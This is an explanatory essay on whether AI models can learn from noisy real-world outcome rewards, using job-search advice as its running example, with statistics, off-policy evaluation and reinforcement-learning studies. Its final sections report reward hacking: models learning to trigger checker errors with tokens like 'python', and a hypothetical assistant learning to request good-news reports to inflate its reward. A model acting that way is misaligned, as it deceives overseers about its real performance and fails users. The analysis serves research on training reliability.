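A longer follow-up often doesn't give a clearer result, even though advice can affect people for years. Lewis and colleagues show why, using advertising. If an advert keeps selling goods after the campaign ends, its total effect grows each week, but so does the number of purchases that have nothing to do with the advert. If each week's sales are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of total sales grows with the square root of the number of weeks. An extra week then makes the result clearer only if its effect is more than about half the average of the earlier weeks. If sales rise by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, for example, this rule requires a rise of at least 1.75% in the third (the exact threshold is about 1.6%). Advertisers therefore usually measure sales for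 only one to four weeks after a campaign.

Averaging over several months helps less with people's earnings, because somebody who earns a lot in March usually earns a lot in April. Suppose advice raises monthly pay by the same amount indefinitely. If a person's pay in each month were independent of their pay in other months, measuring average pay over a year instead of a single month would cut the number of people needed to a twelfth. If the correlation between any two months is 0.9, it cuts that number by only 9%.

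Many effects of job-search advice probably fade, since people who got the worse advice eventually find work too. Suppose that after two years 85% of people given advice A have jobs, compared with 85.5% of those given advice B. The developer would then need about 79,000 people per arm instead of 9,800. Cantrell and colleagues point out that forecasts made at the start are also likely to be less accurate over a longer period, because small differences between people have time to widen and more can happen to them. Adjusting for the forecast would then reduce the number of people needed by less. The developer would also lose touch with more participants over the longer period.

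Waiting helps when the effect grows faster than the spread of outcomes. Suppose a developer's model advises one group of people to take the first job available and another to train for a new trade. After six months, 50% of the first group have jobs but only 45% of the second, because some are still on courses. After three years, the figures are 70% and 76%. A trial would need about 1,560 people per group to detect the six-month difference, but only about 850 to detect the three-year difference. If the developer rewarded employment at six months, it could measure the difference reliably but would train its model to give the advice that leaves fewer people employed after three years.

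## Can records of ordinary use replace randomised comparisons?

The job-search trial needs 19,600 people, and a widely used assistant could advise that many in a day. If the developer also learned how they fared, its log (the stored prompts, responses and outcomes) would soon hold more outcomes than any trial of AI advice has collected. But in ordinary use, the advice people get depends partly on who they are and what they ask, rather than being assigned at random as in a trial.

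### A precise wrong answer

Suppose the true benefit of advice B is 1 percentage point, or 0.02 standard deviations. Determined job seekers are more likely to ask how to approach a former employer, so more of them get advice B. Say 57.5% of the people with advice B are determined, compared with 42.5% of those with advice A, and determination raises anyone's chance of getting a job by 10 points. The advice B group will then do 1.5 points better for this reason alone (0.15 × 10), which is 0.03 standard deviations. This is called confounding, because determination influences both which advice people get and whether they find a job.

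Adding records narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias. With a million records split equally between the two kinds of advice, the standard error is √(2/500,000), or 0.002. The developer will get an estimate near 0.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.046 to 0.054, which excludes the true effect of 0.02. A log of 2,000 records has the same bias, but its interval is wide enough (about 0.09 either side) to include the true effect about 90% of the time.

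If determined people preferred advice A instead, the estimate would be about −0.01, which is five standard errors below zero. The developer would then reward the worse advice on evidence that looked overwhelming.

A randomised trial with about 2,200 people per arm has a standard error of 0.03, the same size as the log's bias. For this comparison, a million records are therefore about as accurate as 4,400 randomised outcomes, and another million would barely improve the accuracy.

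### One wellness programme, measured both ways

The usual remedy is to adjust for whatever the records show about people. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, tested how well this works. They offered a wellness programme to 3,300 randomly chosen employees of the University of Illinois and kept another 1,534 as a control group. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online health questionnaire and activities such as weight-management classes. Of the people offered it, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year. Because employees chose whether to take part, the same data allow both a randomised comparison, between those offered the programme and the control group, and an ordinary one, between people who took part and people who didn't.

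Among people offered the programme, participants' medical spending was $138 a month lower than non-participants'. Adjusting for many earlier characteristics reduced the gap to $104. An evaluator with no control group could have concluded that the programme saved more than $1,200 a year per participant.

The randomised comparison takes the difference in spending between everyone who was offered the programme and everyone who wasn't, then scales it up because only some took part. It gave an increase of $52 a month per participant, with a standard error of $59. That is consistent with no effect, but even the 99% interval narrowly excludes a saving of $104. The most likely explanation for the apparent saving is that thriftier or healthier people signed up. In the year before the programme, participants had already spent $1,384 less than non-participants, or about $115 a month.

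The pattern was similar for exercise. After adjustment, participants were 2.4 percentage points more likely than non-participants to enter a local running event, while the randomised estimate was a 1.1-point decrease. For visits to the campus gym, the non-random estimate was nearly three times the randomised one, though the randomised estimate was too imprecise to rule out the larger figure.

Participants were also more likely to have taken sick leave before the programme, so self-selection didn't always make them look better. A developer therefore can't assume that its log always overstates the benefit and reduce every estimate by a standard amount.

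Critics of the study pointed out that other wellness programmes might work better. In their reply, *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs* (2020), Reif, Jones and Molitor agreed, but argued that comparing volunteers with everyone else is not a reliable way to find out. The same problem arose with people who followed the chatbot's advice in the AI Security Institute's trial, and with advertisers who target likely buyers. The Illinois study alone can't show that adjusting for differences between groups always fails, but its researchers had surveys, insurance claims and employment records, and an AI developer will usually know much less about its users.

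### When the model's sampling does the randomising

A language model's log has one advantage over the records of a wellness programme, because the model usually draws its response at random, according to the probabilities in its policy. If a hundred people send exactly the same prompt, each gets advice A or advice B at random. Their determination can affect the draw only through the prompt, which includes the earlier conversation and any personal details the model has stored.

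People who send different prompts face different probabilities, so the developer has to weight the outcomes. Call the policy that produced the log π₀ and the policy the developer wants to evaluate π. For a prompt x and a response a, let q(x, a) be the average outcome. The log contains each response with probability π₀(a|x), so its outcomes for that prompt average

Σ π₀(a|x) × q(x, a)

over the possible responses. The developer wants the same sum with π in place of π₀. It can get this by multiplying each outcome by the ratio of the two probabilities, because π₀ cancels:

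Σ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × q(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) × q(x, a)

The estimate from n records is therefore

(1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

This method, called inverse-probability weighting, is unbiased if the recorded probabilities are correct, the developer observes every outcome, and the old policy had some chance of giving every response that the new one might give. A model that always gives its most probable answer does not meet the last condition.

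In the following example, 1,000 people mention former colleagues in their prompt and 1,000 don't. The numbers are expected values, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Prompt | Advice | Probability | People | Employed | Employed ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions colleagues | A | 0.2 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Mentions colleagues | B | 0.8 | 800 | 496 | 620 |
| Doesn't mention them | A | 0.8 | 800 | 320 | 400 |
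| Doesn't mention them | B | 0.2 | 200 | 84 | 420 |

In the raw log, 58% of people who got advice B have jobs, compared with 44% of people who got advice A. To estimate the result of always giving B, each person who got B has a weight of 1 divided by their probability of getting B, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The weighted number of people with jobs is 1,040 out of 2,000, or 52%. The same calculation for advice A gives 50%, so weighting recovers the true difference of 2 percentage points from an apparent difference of 14.

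### How the variance grows

Weighting reduces precision because a few records with large weights can dominate the estimate. If everybody sends the same prompt and the model gives each kind of advice half the time, the developer needs the usual 19,600 people. If the model gives advice B 80% of the time, the developer needs about 30,600, and at 99% about 495,000, because so few people get advice A.

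Whole responses are much harder to reweight than a choice between two kinds of advice. A model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of the answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that small differences between two models accumulate over the response. Suppose a response contains 100 places where the old model chose evenly between two words and the new one prefers one of them 60% of the time. Each place multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04 (0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5), and 1.04¹⁰⁰ is about 50. A million old records are then about as informative as 20,000 from the new model. With 200 such places, they are about as informative as 400.

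These figures use the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to evaluate other model configurations from a log of one Llama model's responses to 4,961 prompts from a public chat platform. With a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the effective sample size was 0.6% of the log, or about 30 responses. For a larger Llama model, it was 0.7%.

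The figure was only 26% even for an identical model with an identical prompt, when it should have been 100%. Landesberg and Narayan computed the probabilities afterwards by passing each response back through the model, and they suspect technical mismatches between this step and the original sampling. A developer that runs its own model could record the probabilities as the model generates each response, which should avoid much of this problem.

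Smoothing out the extreme weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The original model had seldom written the kind of response that was typical of the other configurations, and weighting cannot supply outcomes for responses that nobody received. The outcomes in this test were quality scores from another language model, and a measure such as employment six months later would be far noisier.

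Xiang and colleagues propose weighting responses by how close they are in meaning to those of the new model, instead of by their exact probabilities. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives in their tests, but responses with similar meanings don't always lead to similar results. For example, advice to phone an employer is close in meaning to advice to email one, but the developer may want to measure the difference between them.

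When comparing two kinds of advice, A and B, the developer can use a simpler method, which is to sample the old model 100 times on each prompt and take the share of answers that give B as the probability of B. This keeps the weights small. The result applies to A and B as the old model words them, so it carries over to a new model only if the wording within each kind makes little difference.

A developer can also choose the probabilities in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the policy used to gather data greatly affects accuracy, even with the same estimator. In one simulation, the policy under evaluation used only the ten best actions. With only 1,000 records, data from a policy that chose evenly among all actions often gave estimates close to zero or one, presumably because few records contained any of those ten actions. For the job seekers, the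 developer would want the model to choose evenly between advice A and advice B and give no other answers, which amounts to running a trial inside the product.

### Follow-up questions

Sampling randomises the response to a prompt, but people's later prompts depend on the earlier responses. Suppose the advice makes no difference, and half of 1,000 job seekers have useful contacts. Of those with contacts, 60% find work, compared with 40% of the rest. The model randomly gives advice A to 500 people and advice B to the other 500. The 250 people who got advice B and have no contacts then tell the model they have none, and it switches them to advice A.

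If the developer sorts people by the last advice they received, 60% of the advice B group have jobs, because everybody left in it has contacts. The advice A group includes the people who switched, and only 47% of the whole group have jobs. Sorting by the first response gives 50% for both groups, which is correct. The developer must then count the rest of the conversation as part of the first response's effect.

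Evaluating a policy over a full conversation would require multiplying the probability ratios from every turn, which makes the weights even more extreme. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, avoided this by evaluating each turn separately. They reduced the health coach's decisions to which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and they capped every weight at 50. They state that their estimates don't give an unbiased value for a policy over a long conversation. The study had only seven users, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about coaching.

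### Good news, bad news and no news

A log contains an outcome only if somebody reports it, and having a job may affect whether people report back. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 job seekers are split evenly at random between advice A and advice B, and 50% find work after A and 52% after B. Of those without jobs, 20% report back after either kind of advice. Of those who found work after advice A, 40% report back, because many were still using the assistant to write applications. Only 30% of those who found work after advice B report back, because they got the job through a former colleague and had stopped using the assistant.

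| | Advice A | Advice B |
|---|---|---|
| People advised | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Have jobs | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| Have jobs and report | 2,000 | 1,560 |
| Have no job and report | 1,000 | 960 |
| Employment among reports | 66.7% | 61.9% |

Advice A appears nearly 5 points better, although advice B is actually 2 points better. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the bias arises afterwards.

If people with jobs had reported at the same rate under both kinds of advice, B would still have ranked higher (68.4% to 66.7%), though both figures would be far too high. The developer can thus tolerate a bias towards good news if it is the same in both groups. But the ranking reverses if the share of employed people with advice B who report falls from 40% to below 37%.

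The problem is worse if people report only good news, because every recorded outcome is then a success and both kinds of advice have a recorded employment rate of 100%. Dividing successes by the number of people advised gives 20% for advice A and 15.6% for advice B in this example, which is still the wrong order. Counting failures has the same weakness if people return only to complain.

More users would not help. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use a formula that shows why:

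error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number of people whose answers are recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcome and whether it gets recorded. For advice A, ρ is about 0.22, the square root is 1.53 and σ is 0.5, so the error is 16.7 points. With 10 million people and the same reporting rates, all three terms and the error stay the same. A random sample of nine people would have a standard error of 16.7 points.

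Similarly, a survey of Facebook users in spring 2021 collected about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose of a Covid vaccine by 17 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, had an error of only about 4 points by mid-May.

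Ozolcer and Bae tried to correct for missing ratings by predicting who would leave one and giving more weight to ratings from people who seemed unlikely to. This works if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with good results are as likely to report them as those with bad results. That assumption is in doubt for employment. A better approach is to choose a random sample of users, regardless of what they have reported, and try hard to reach all of them. Official employment records would avoid the problem if users consented to their use.

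### What a small randomised sample adds to a large log

Recorded probabilities also can't correct for users' choice of model, because sampling randomises only the responses within each model. People who pay for the stronger of two models may have more savings or more at stake. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this case in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. Their method combines a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a replay of every model on stored prompts.

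They prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to estimate how well each model would do, without the log. The experiment measures the average outcome of a given response to a given prompt, and the replay gives how often each model would produce that response. Averaging the outcomes, weighted by these frequencies, gives each model's value. The log can reduce random error, but the comparison is fair without it.

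In one test, Jin and Syrgkanis chose among 20 models for summarising news articles. They measured regret, here the gap between the chosen model's score and the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Randomised outcomes | Method | Regret, log of 2,000 | Regret, log of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0140 |
| 20 | Best method using the log | 0.0128 | 0.0120 |
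| 200 | Experiment only | 0.0121 | 0.0118 |
| 200 | Best method using the log | 0.0128 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomised outcomes, the log appeared to help. With 200, the experiment alone did about as well as it did with 20,000 extra records. But the differences are small. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret should be the same in both columns, yet with 20 outcomes it differs by 0.003, about as much as the apparent benefit of the log.

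A method that used only the log did nearly as well as the best one, so the test also doesn't show that confounding ruins a log in practice. Jin and Syrgkanis built the logs and experiments by resampling summaries that a language model had scored. Those scores contain little of the noise in people's lives, so 200 randomised outcomes would not be enough for the job seekers. The proof covers only single responses, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden traits affect what the model writes next.

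Measuring the log's bias with a small trial and subtracting it gains nothing for a single comparison. If the log gives 0.05 and the trial gives 0.01, the estimated bias is 0.04, and subtracting it from 0.05 gives back the trial's 0.01, with all of the trial's noise. The correction helps only if many comparisons share the same bias, so that several small trials can estimate it together. The Illinois participants looked better than their colleagues on medical spending but worse on sick leave, which suggests that different comparisons may not share the same bias.

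A safer approach is to train a forecast on the log and use that forecast to adjust a trial's outcomes, since a biased forecast doesn't bias the trial. The developer could also randomise 2% of its next million job seekers between the two kinds of advice, which would provide the 20,000 people it needs. It could then spend its money on finding out what happened to each of them.

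## Can a model learn from rewards that are individually unreliable?

Ana got the worse advice and found work, so rewarding that response for her outcome would reinforce the worse advice. But developers train models on thousands of rewards, and the errors in them may cancel out. This is the best argument for outcome rewards, and the mathematics behind it is sound. But the argument fails if the errors depend on what the model says, and averaging them out doesn't reduce the number of outcomes a developer needs.

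### Why random errors cancel

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy-gradient update. The model gives a response a to a prompt x and receives a reward r. Its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, then change by

Δθ = η × r × ∇ log π(a|x)

Here ∇ log π(a|x) is the change in the parameters that raises the response's log probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The update raises the response's probability more when the reward is larger.

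Write the reward as q + e again, where q is the contribution of the advice and e is noise. The average update is then

E[Δθ] = η × E[q × ∇ log π(a|x)] + η × E[e × ∇ log π(a|x)]

If the noise averages zero for each response, the second term is zero, because positive and negative errors multiply the same direction and cancel. So on average, the model changes exactly as it would if the developer could observe q and use it as the reward.

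Noise doesn't change the average update direction if its average is the same for every response, even if that average isn't zero. Suppose a hiring boom adds an amount c to everybody's outcome. The extra term in the average update is c × Σ π(a|x) × ∇ log π(a|x), which equals c × ∇ Σ π(a|x). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum doesn't change and the term is zero. For the same reason, a developer can subtract a baseline from every reward without changing the average direction.

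Suppose the model in the running example gives advice B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is a single adjustable number. At z = 0, it gives each kind of advice half the time, and ∇ log π is 0.5 for advice B and −0.5 for advice A. The baseline is the average employment rate, 0.51. Ana's outcome changes z by (1 − 0.51) × (−0.5) × η, or −0.245η. Ben's changes it by (0 − 0.51) × 0.5 × η, or −0.255η. Both updates make advice A more likely, but the average update over all job seekers is +0.005η, which makes advice B more likely.

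A typical update is therefore about 50 times as large as the mean of all the updates. Over N people, the consistent push towards advice B grows in proportion to N, while the random part grows only in proportion to √N. For the push to be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the random part, as in a trial with 80% power, √N must be 2.8 × 50, or 140. N is then 19,600, the same number of people as in the two-arm trial.

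A model can learn from individually unreliable rewards, but it needs about as many outcomes as a trial would, and the developer has to keep the learning rate low enough to use all of them. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, outcomes from 19,600 people move z by about 1, which raises the probability of advice B from 50% to roughly 73%. With η = 0.1, the first 2,000 people would move z about as far on average, but in about one training run in five the model would end up favouring advice A.

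The argument fails if the average error differs between responses, because the update then follows q plus that error. Sampling responses at random doesn't prevent errors that arise after the response, such as differences in who reports back.

### What one outcome is worth

Reward reliability is the share of variance in rewards that comes from differences in the quality of advice. If the model gives advice A and advice B equally often, q is always 0.01 away from its mean of 0.51, so its variance is 0.01², or 0.0001. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25. A per-response reward therefore has a reliability of 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004.

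Suppose the developer instead rewards each kind of advice by the average of n outcomes. The variance of the noise falls to 0.25/n, and

reliability = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.25/n)

For a reliability of 0.8, the noise variance has to be 0.000025, a quarter of the quality variance. That takes 10,000 outcomes for each piece of advice. A reliability of 0.5 takes 2,500.

A good rater's comparison provides far more information than a comparison of outcomes between two random job seekers. A comparison scores +1 if it favours advice B, −1 if it favours advice A, and 0 if it favours neither. A random pair of job seekers favours B 26% of the time and A 24% of the time, so the average score is 0.02 and the variance is about 0.50. A rater who picks the better advice, B, 70% of the time has an average score of 0.40 (0.70 − 0.30) and a variance of 0.84 (1 − 0.40²).

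The number of comparisons needed for a given level of certainty is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average. This ratio is about 1,250 for the pairs of job seekers and 5.25 for the rater, so one of her judgments provides as much information as about 240 pairs. Multiplying each ratio by 2.8² gives the number needed for 80% power, which is about 41 judgments or 9,800 pairs. A rater who is right only 51.4% of the time provides as much information per comparison as a pair of outcomes.

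This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters prefer advice that sounds confident, all 41 may choose the worse answer. Adding raters helps if each has a 70% chance of being right about every question, but not if they are all wrong about the same 30% of questions. Outcomes from a randomised comparison can reveal a shared mistake, but the developer would need thousands of outcomes for each question it wanted to check.

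### Several answers but only one life

The usual remedy for noisy rewards is to compare several responses to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the reward in the update is replaced by an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), a model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem, and a program checked each one. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. A hard problem lowers the rewards of all 16 answers, so subtracting the group mean removes the effect of difficulty.

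For Ana, the same subtraction would remove the effects of her city, her trade and her savings. But the developer would need to know how her search turned out after each of the 16 pieces of advice, and she can follow only one. With a single outcome, her reward equals the group mean, so the advantage is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The developer could group eight people who sent similar prompts. Subtracting their average outcome would remove only what the eight have in common, which a forecast based on the prompt would also do, and leave each person's own luck. In GRPO, a maths problem stops changing the model once the model answers it correctly every time, because all the advantages are then zero. Job seekers' outcomes would still vary even if all eight got equally good advice. If half of such people find work, all eight outcomes will be identical less than 1% of the time. Nearly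 every group will therefore contain apparent winners and losers, and training will keep pushing the model in random directions.

Forecasting is an exception, because one real-world outcome can score many answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained models on forecasting questions using GRPO and several alternatives. With GRPO, the model gave four answers to each question, and all four could be scored against the same event because a forecast doesn't change what happens. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes similar work by Jeen and colleagues, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past yes/no questions and reported notable improvements on a forecasting benchmark.

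Jeen and colleagues based the reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model makes one forecast of 60% and another of 80%.

| | Score for 60% forecast | Score for 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (60% of the time) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
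| Event doesn't happen (40%) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A single event still can't reliably show which forecast is better, because the worse one gets the better score 60% of the time. But about 190 questions like this one would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart with 80% power, because both get a score on every question.

In the example, errors would no longer cancel if the developer divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two, this division turns any gap between the scores into advantages of +1 and −1. The 80% forecast then has an average advantage of +0.2 (0.6 − 0.4), so training would favour the overconfident answer even though its average score is worse. Turtel and colleagues tested a version of GRPO without this division. They argue that this version better preserves the influence of large errors and improves calibration, meaning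 the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen.

We can also reuse a question settled last year to score a later model's forecasts, provided the model doesn't already know the answer. We can use Ana's outcome to score forecasts of how she would fare after advice A, but not of how she would have fared after advice B.

### A limit on every method

A developer might hope to save outcomes by choosing more cleverly who gets which advice. Statisticians study this as best-arm identification. A method samples several options, each of which gives random rewards, until it can say which has the highest average. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of samples that any such method needs on average. For two kinds of advice, the bound reduces to

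outcomes ≥ 8 × (σ²/Δ²) × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, Δ is the gap between the averages, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing the worse advice. In the running example, σ²/Δ² is 0.25/0.0004, or 625. With δ at 5%, the bound is about 13,250 outcomes in total.

The bound applies to methods that must keep the error rate to 5% whatever the gap turns out to be. Choosing whichever advice did better in a trial can take fewer people than the bound because it doesn't meet that requirement. With about 6,800 people, this rule is right 95% of the time if the gap is 2 points, but less often if the gap is smaller.

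The bound can't be improved much. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) presents a method that exactly matches the corresponding bound for two options with normally distributed rewards and known variances. Reinforcement learning is also subject to the bound. If a training method reliably ends up preferring the better advice, it has identified that advice, so it needs at least the minimum number of outcomes required by any method of identification.

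Adaptive sampling, which uses early results to decide what to try next, helps when some options are clearly bad. *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) describes a method in which the number of samples needed for each option grows with σ²/Δ² (plus a smaller term in 1/Δ), where σ² is the variance of the option's results and Δ is its distance from the best option. By that formula, advice that is 10 points worse than the best takes roughly a twentieth as many outcomes to reject as advice that is 2 points worse. But each round depends on the results of the one before, so if a round takes six months, the developer can complete only two a year.

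### Selecting the luckiest response

Developers can also train by selection, in which they sample many responses, keep those with the highest rewards, and train the model to imitate them. Noise in the rewards then slows learning and also distorts the selection, because the response with the highest reward is usually a lucky one.

Suppose a developer has 16 responses whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of employment, the same spread as in the mix of advice A and advice B. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if the developer could see quality directly, it would gain an average of 1.77 percentage points by choosing the best response.

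With noisy rewards, only part of the winner's lead is real. If R is the reliability, the standard deviation of the rewards is 1/√R times that of quality, so the winner's reward is 1.77/√R points above average. On average, a share R of that lead reflects quality, and the rest is luck. The expected gain in quality is therefore

1.77/√R × R = 1.77 × √R

| Outcomes per response | Reliability | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) | Share of the winner's lead due to luck |
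|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 99.96% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.58 | 20% |

Choosing by single outcomes adds about 0.04 percentage points to the employment rate, or one extra job for every 2,800 people advised. This estimate is too high for yes/no outcomes, because about eight of the 16 responses tie for first place. If the developer picks one of those eight at random, it gains about 0.02 standard deviations. Selection works well with 10,000 outcomes for each response, but the developer then has to follow 160,000 people to choose one response.

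The gain from single outcomes is tiny but positive, so a developer that made a very small adjustment after each selection would eventually improve its model. But if the developer trained heavily on each selected response, the model would copy everything about it, including its length, tone and any bad suggestions, even though the reward was almost entirely luck.

### Experiments with random errors

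In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how well language models learn from faulty rewards. Most used maths or coding problems, where a program can check an answer in seconds. They corrupted the rewards during training, then used correct rewards to test the model.

Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. In one, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, the model learned nothing. Tolerance also varies between models, as a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% reversed.

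Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain the results with one number, J, the probability that a good answer is rewarded minus the probability that a bad one is. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. Their theory predicts that the model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. They trained a small Qwen model on about 10,000 coding problems at several levels of J. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

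| J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3, all errors reject good answers | 16.0% |
| 0.3, all errors accept bad answers | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.2% |

In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors change how fast a model learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. Their experiments are consistent with this, but the training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models trained with noisy rewards were still behind.

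If advice B counts as the good answer, J in the running example is 0.52 − 0.50, or 0.02. That is as uninformative as a perfect checker with 49% of its verdicts reversed. Because J is positive, the theory predicts learning, but this prediction is about the average push and leaves out most of the effect of luck. At J = 0.02, the push is a fifteenth of what it is at J = 0.3, while the random part of each update is at least as large. Matching the ratio of push to luck at J = 0.3 would take at least 225 (15²) times as many rewards. Each of Rad and colleagues' runs used about 164,000 scored answers, so a similar run with outcomes as noisy as the job seekers' would take about 37 million. The runs also involved 1,410 successive updates. If each update had to wait six months for outcomes from the latest version of the model, training would take 705 years.

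Learning also depends on how the errors are arranged. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 coding problems. In their main experiments, they reversed the rewards for every answer in some groups, choosing new groups each time. A model trained with 20% of groups reversed scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct rewards, and a model trained with 30% reversed scored about 2 points lower. These differences are quite uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

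Reversing a whole group changes each advantage A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) × A. With 30% of groups reversed, the average advantage is 40% as large as before and has the same sign.

Reversing individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. One Qwen model's best score was 0.900 out of 1 with correct rewards, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, and 0.864 with 10% of individual answers reversed. That comparison uses only two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Individual errors scramble the ranking within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation means they needn't cancel exactly. People's outcomes resemble the individual errors, because Ana's luck is almost unrelated to Ben's. The more encouraging results, from Lv and colleagues and from Plesner and colleagues, come from errors that a whole group shares.

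### When the errors have a pattern

Zhu and Kang reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by studying errors that don't change. They used an answer key of a model's own wrong answers, so the model was rewarded every time it gave the key's wrong answer to a problem. A model trained on this key scored 9 points lower in maths than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Training on a key of random answers left the model worse than before training.

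Earlier work had reported that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind that claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They also tested five modified training methods, some designed for noisy rewards, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO when half the answers were wrong.

The errors did harm because they matched what the model was already inclined to say. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model earned far higher rewards from the wrong answer key than from the correct one because it easily reproduced its own mistakes. Repeating such a reward reinforces the mistake, whereas fresh random errors tend to average out over repeated rewards.

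A model can also learn to cause the errors that benefit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When another study used a language model as the checker, 94% of the trained model's answers became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checker tended to accept. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a low initial error rate offers little protection if the model can learn to trigger the errors.

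*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found a similar problem with users' reactions. A small language model acted as a shopping assistant for simulated customers in a simulated online shop, attempting 30 tasks a day. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a separate judge model had accepted as successful. The judge was given the customer's reaction but no record of the purchase. Some customers warmly thanked the assistant for trying and then left with nothing, and the judge wrongly accepted some of these attempts as successful.

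On the first night, three of five runs each trained on one to three attempts in which the model politely gave up. The next day, they scored between 0 and 3 out of 100 on a test where untrained models scored about 13, and they never recovered. Nearly all the attempts they ever trained on were failures. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for runs that trained on the true results.

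On reactions set aside for testing, this judge had misread only 2.9% of negative reactions as positive. That average was a poor guide because the errors were concentrated on a reaction that the model could provoke by failing. Chance also played a part, because runs with this kind of judge learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of the training. Kongsilp's model also learned by imitating selected attempts and comparing failed attempts with successful retries, rather than by policy gradient, so the study is closer to selecting lucky responses than to averaging many small updates.

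A later version of the judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. These runs had trained mostly on real successes, though only about two a day. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

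A judge of users' reactions can't recover information that the users don't have. In a second test, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see whether it had done so. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Ana likewise thanks the adviser at the end of a conversation, six months before anyone knows whether she has a job.

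Recording employment instead of gratitude would prevent that mistake, but a model can also learn to cause errors in an outcome reward. Suppose a developer counts a success whenever a user writes back to report a new job, and 20% of users do. Suppose also that ending each answer with a request for good news raises this to 40% without helping anyone find work. Detecting the effect of the request would take about 80 people per arm, compared with 9,800 to detect the benefit of advice B. The model would probably learn to ask for good news long before it learned which advice to give.

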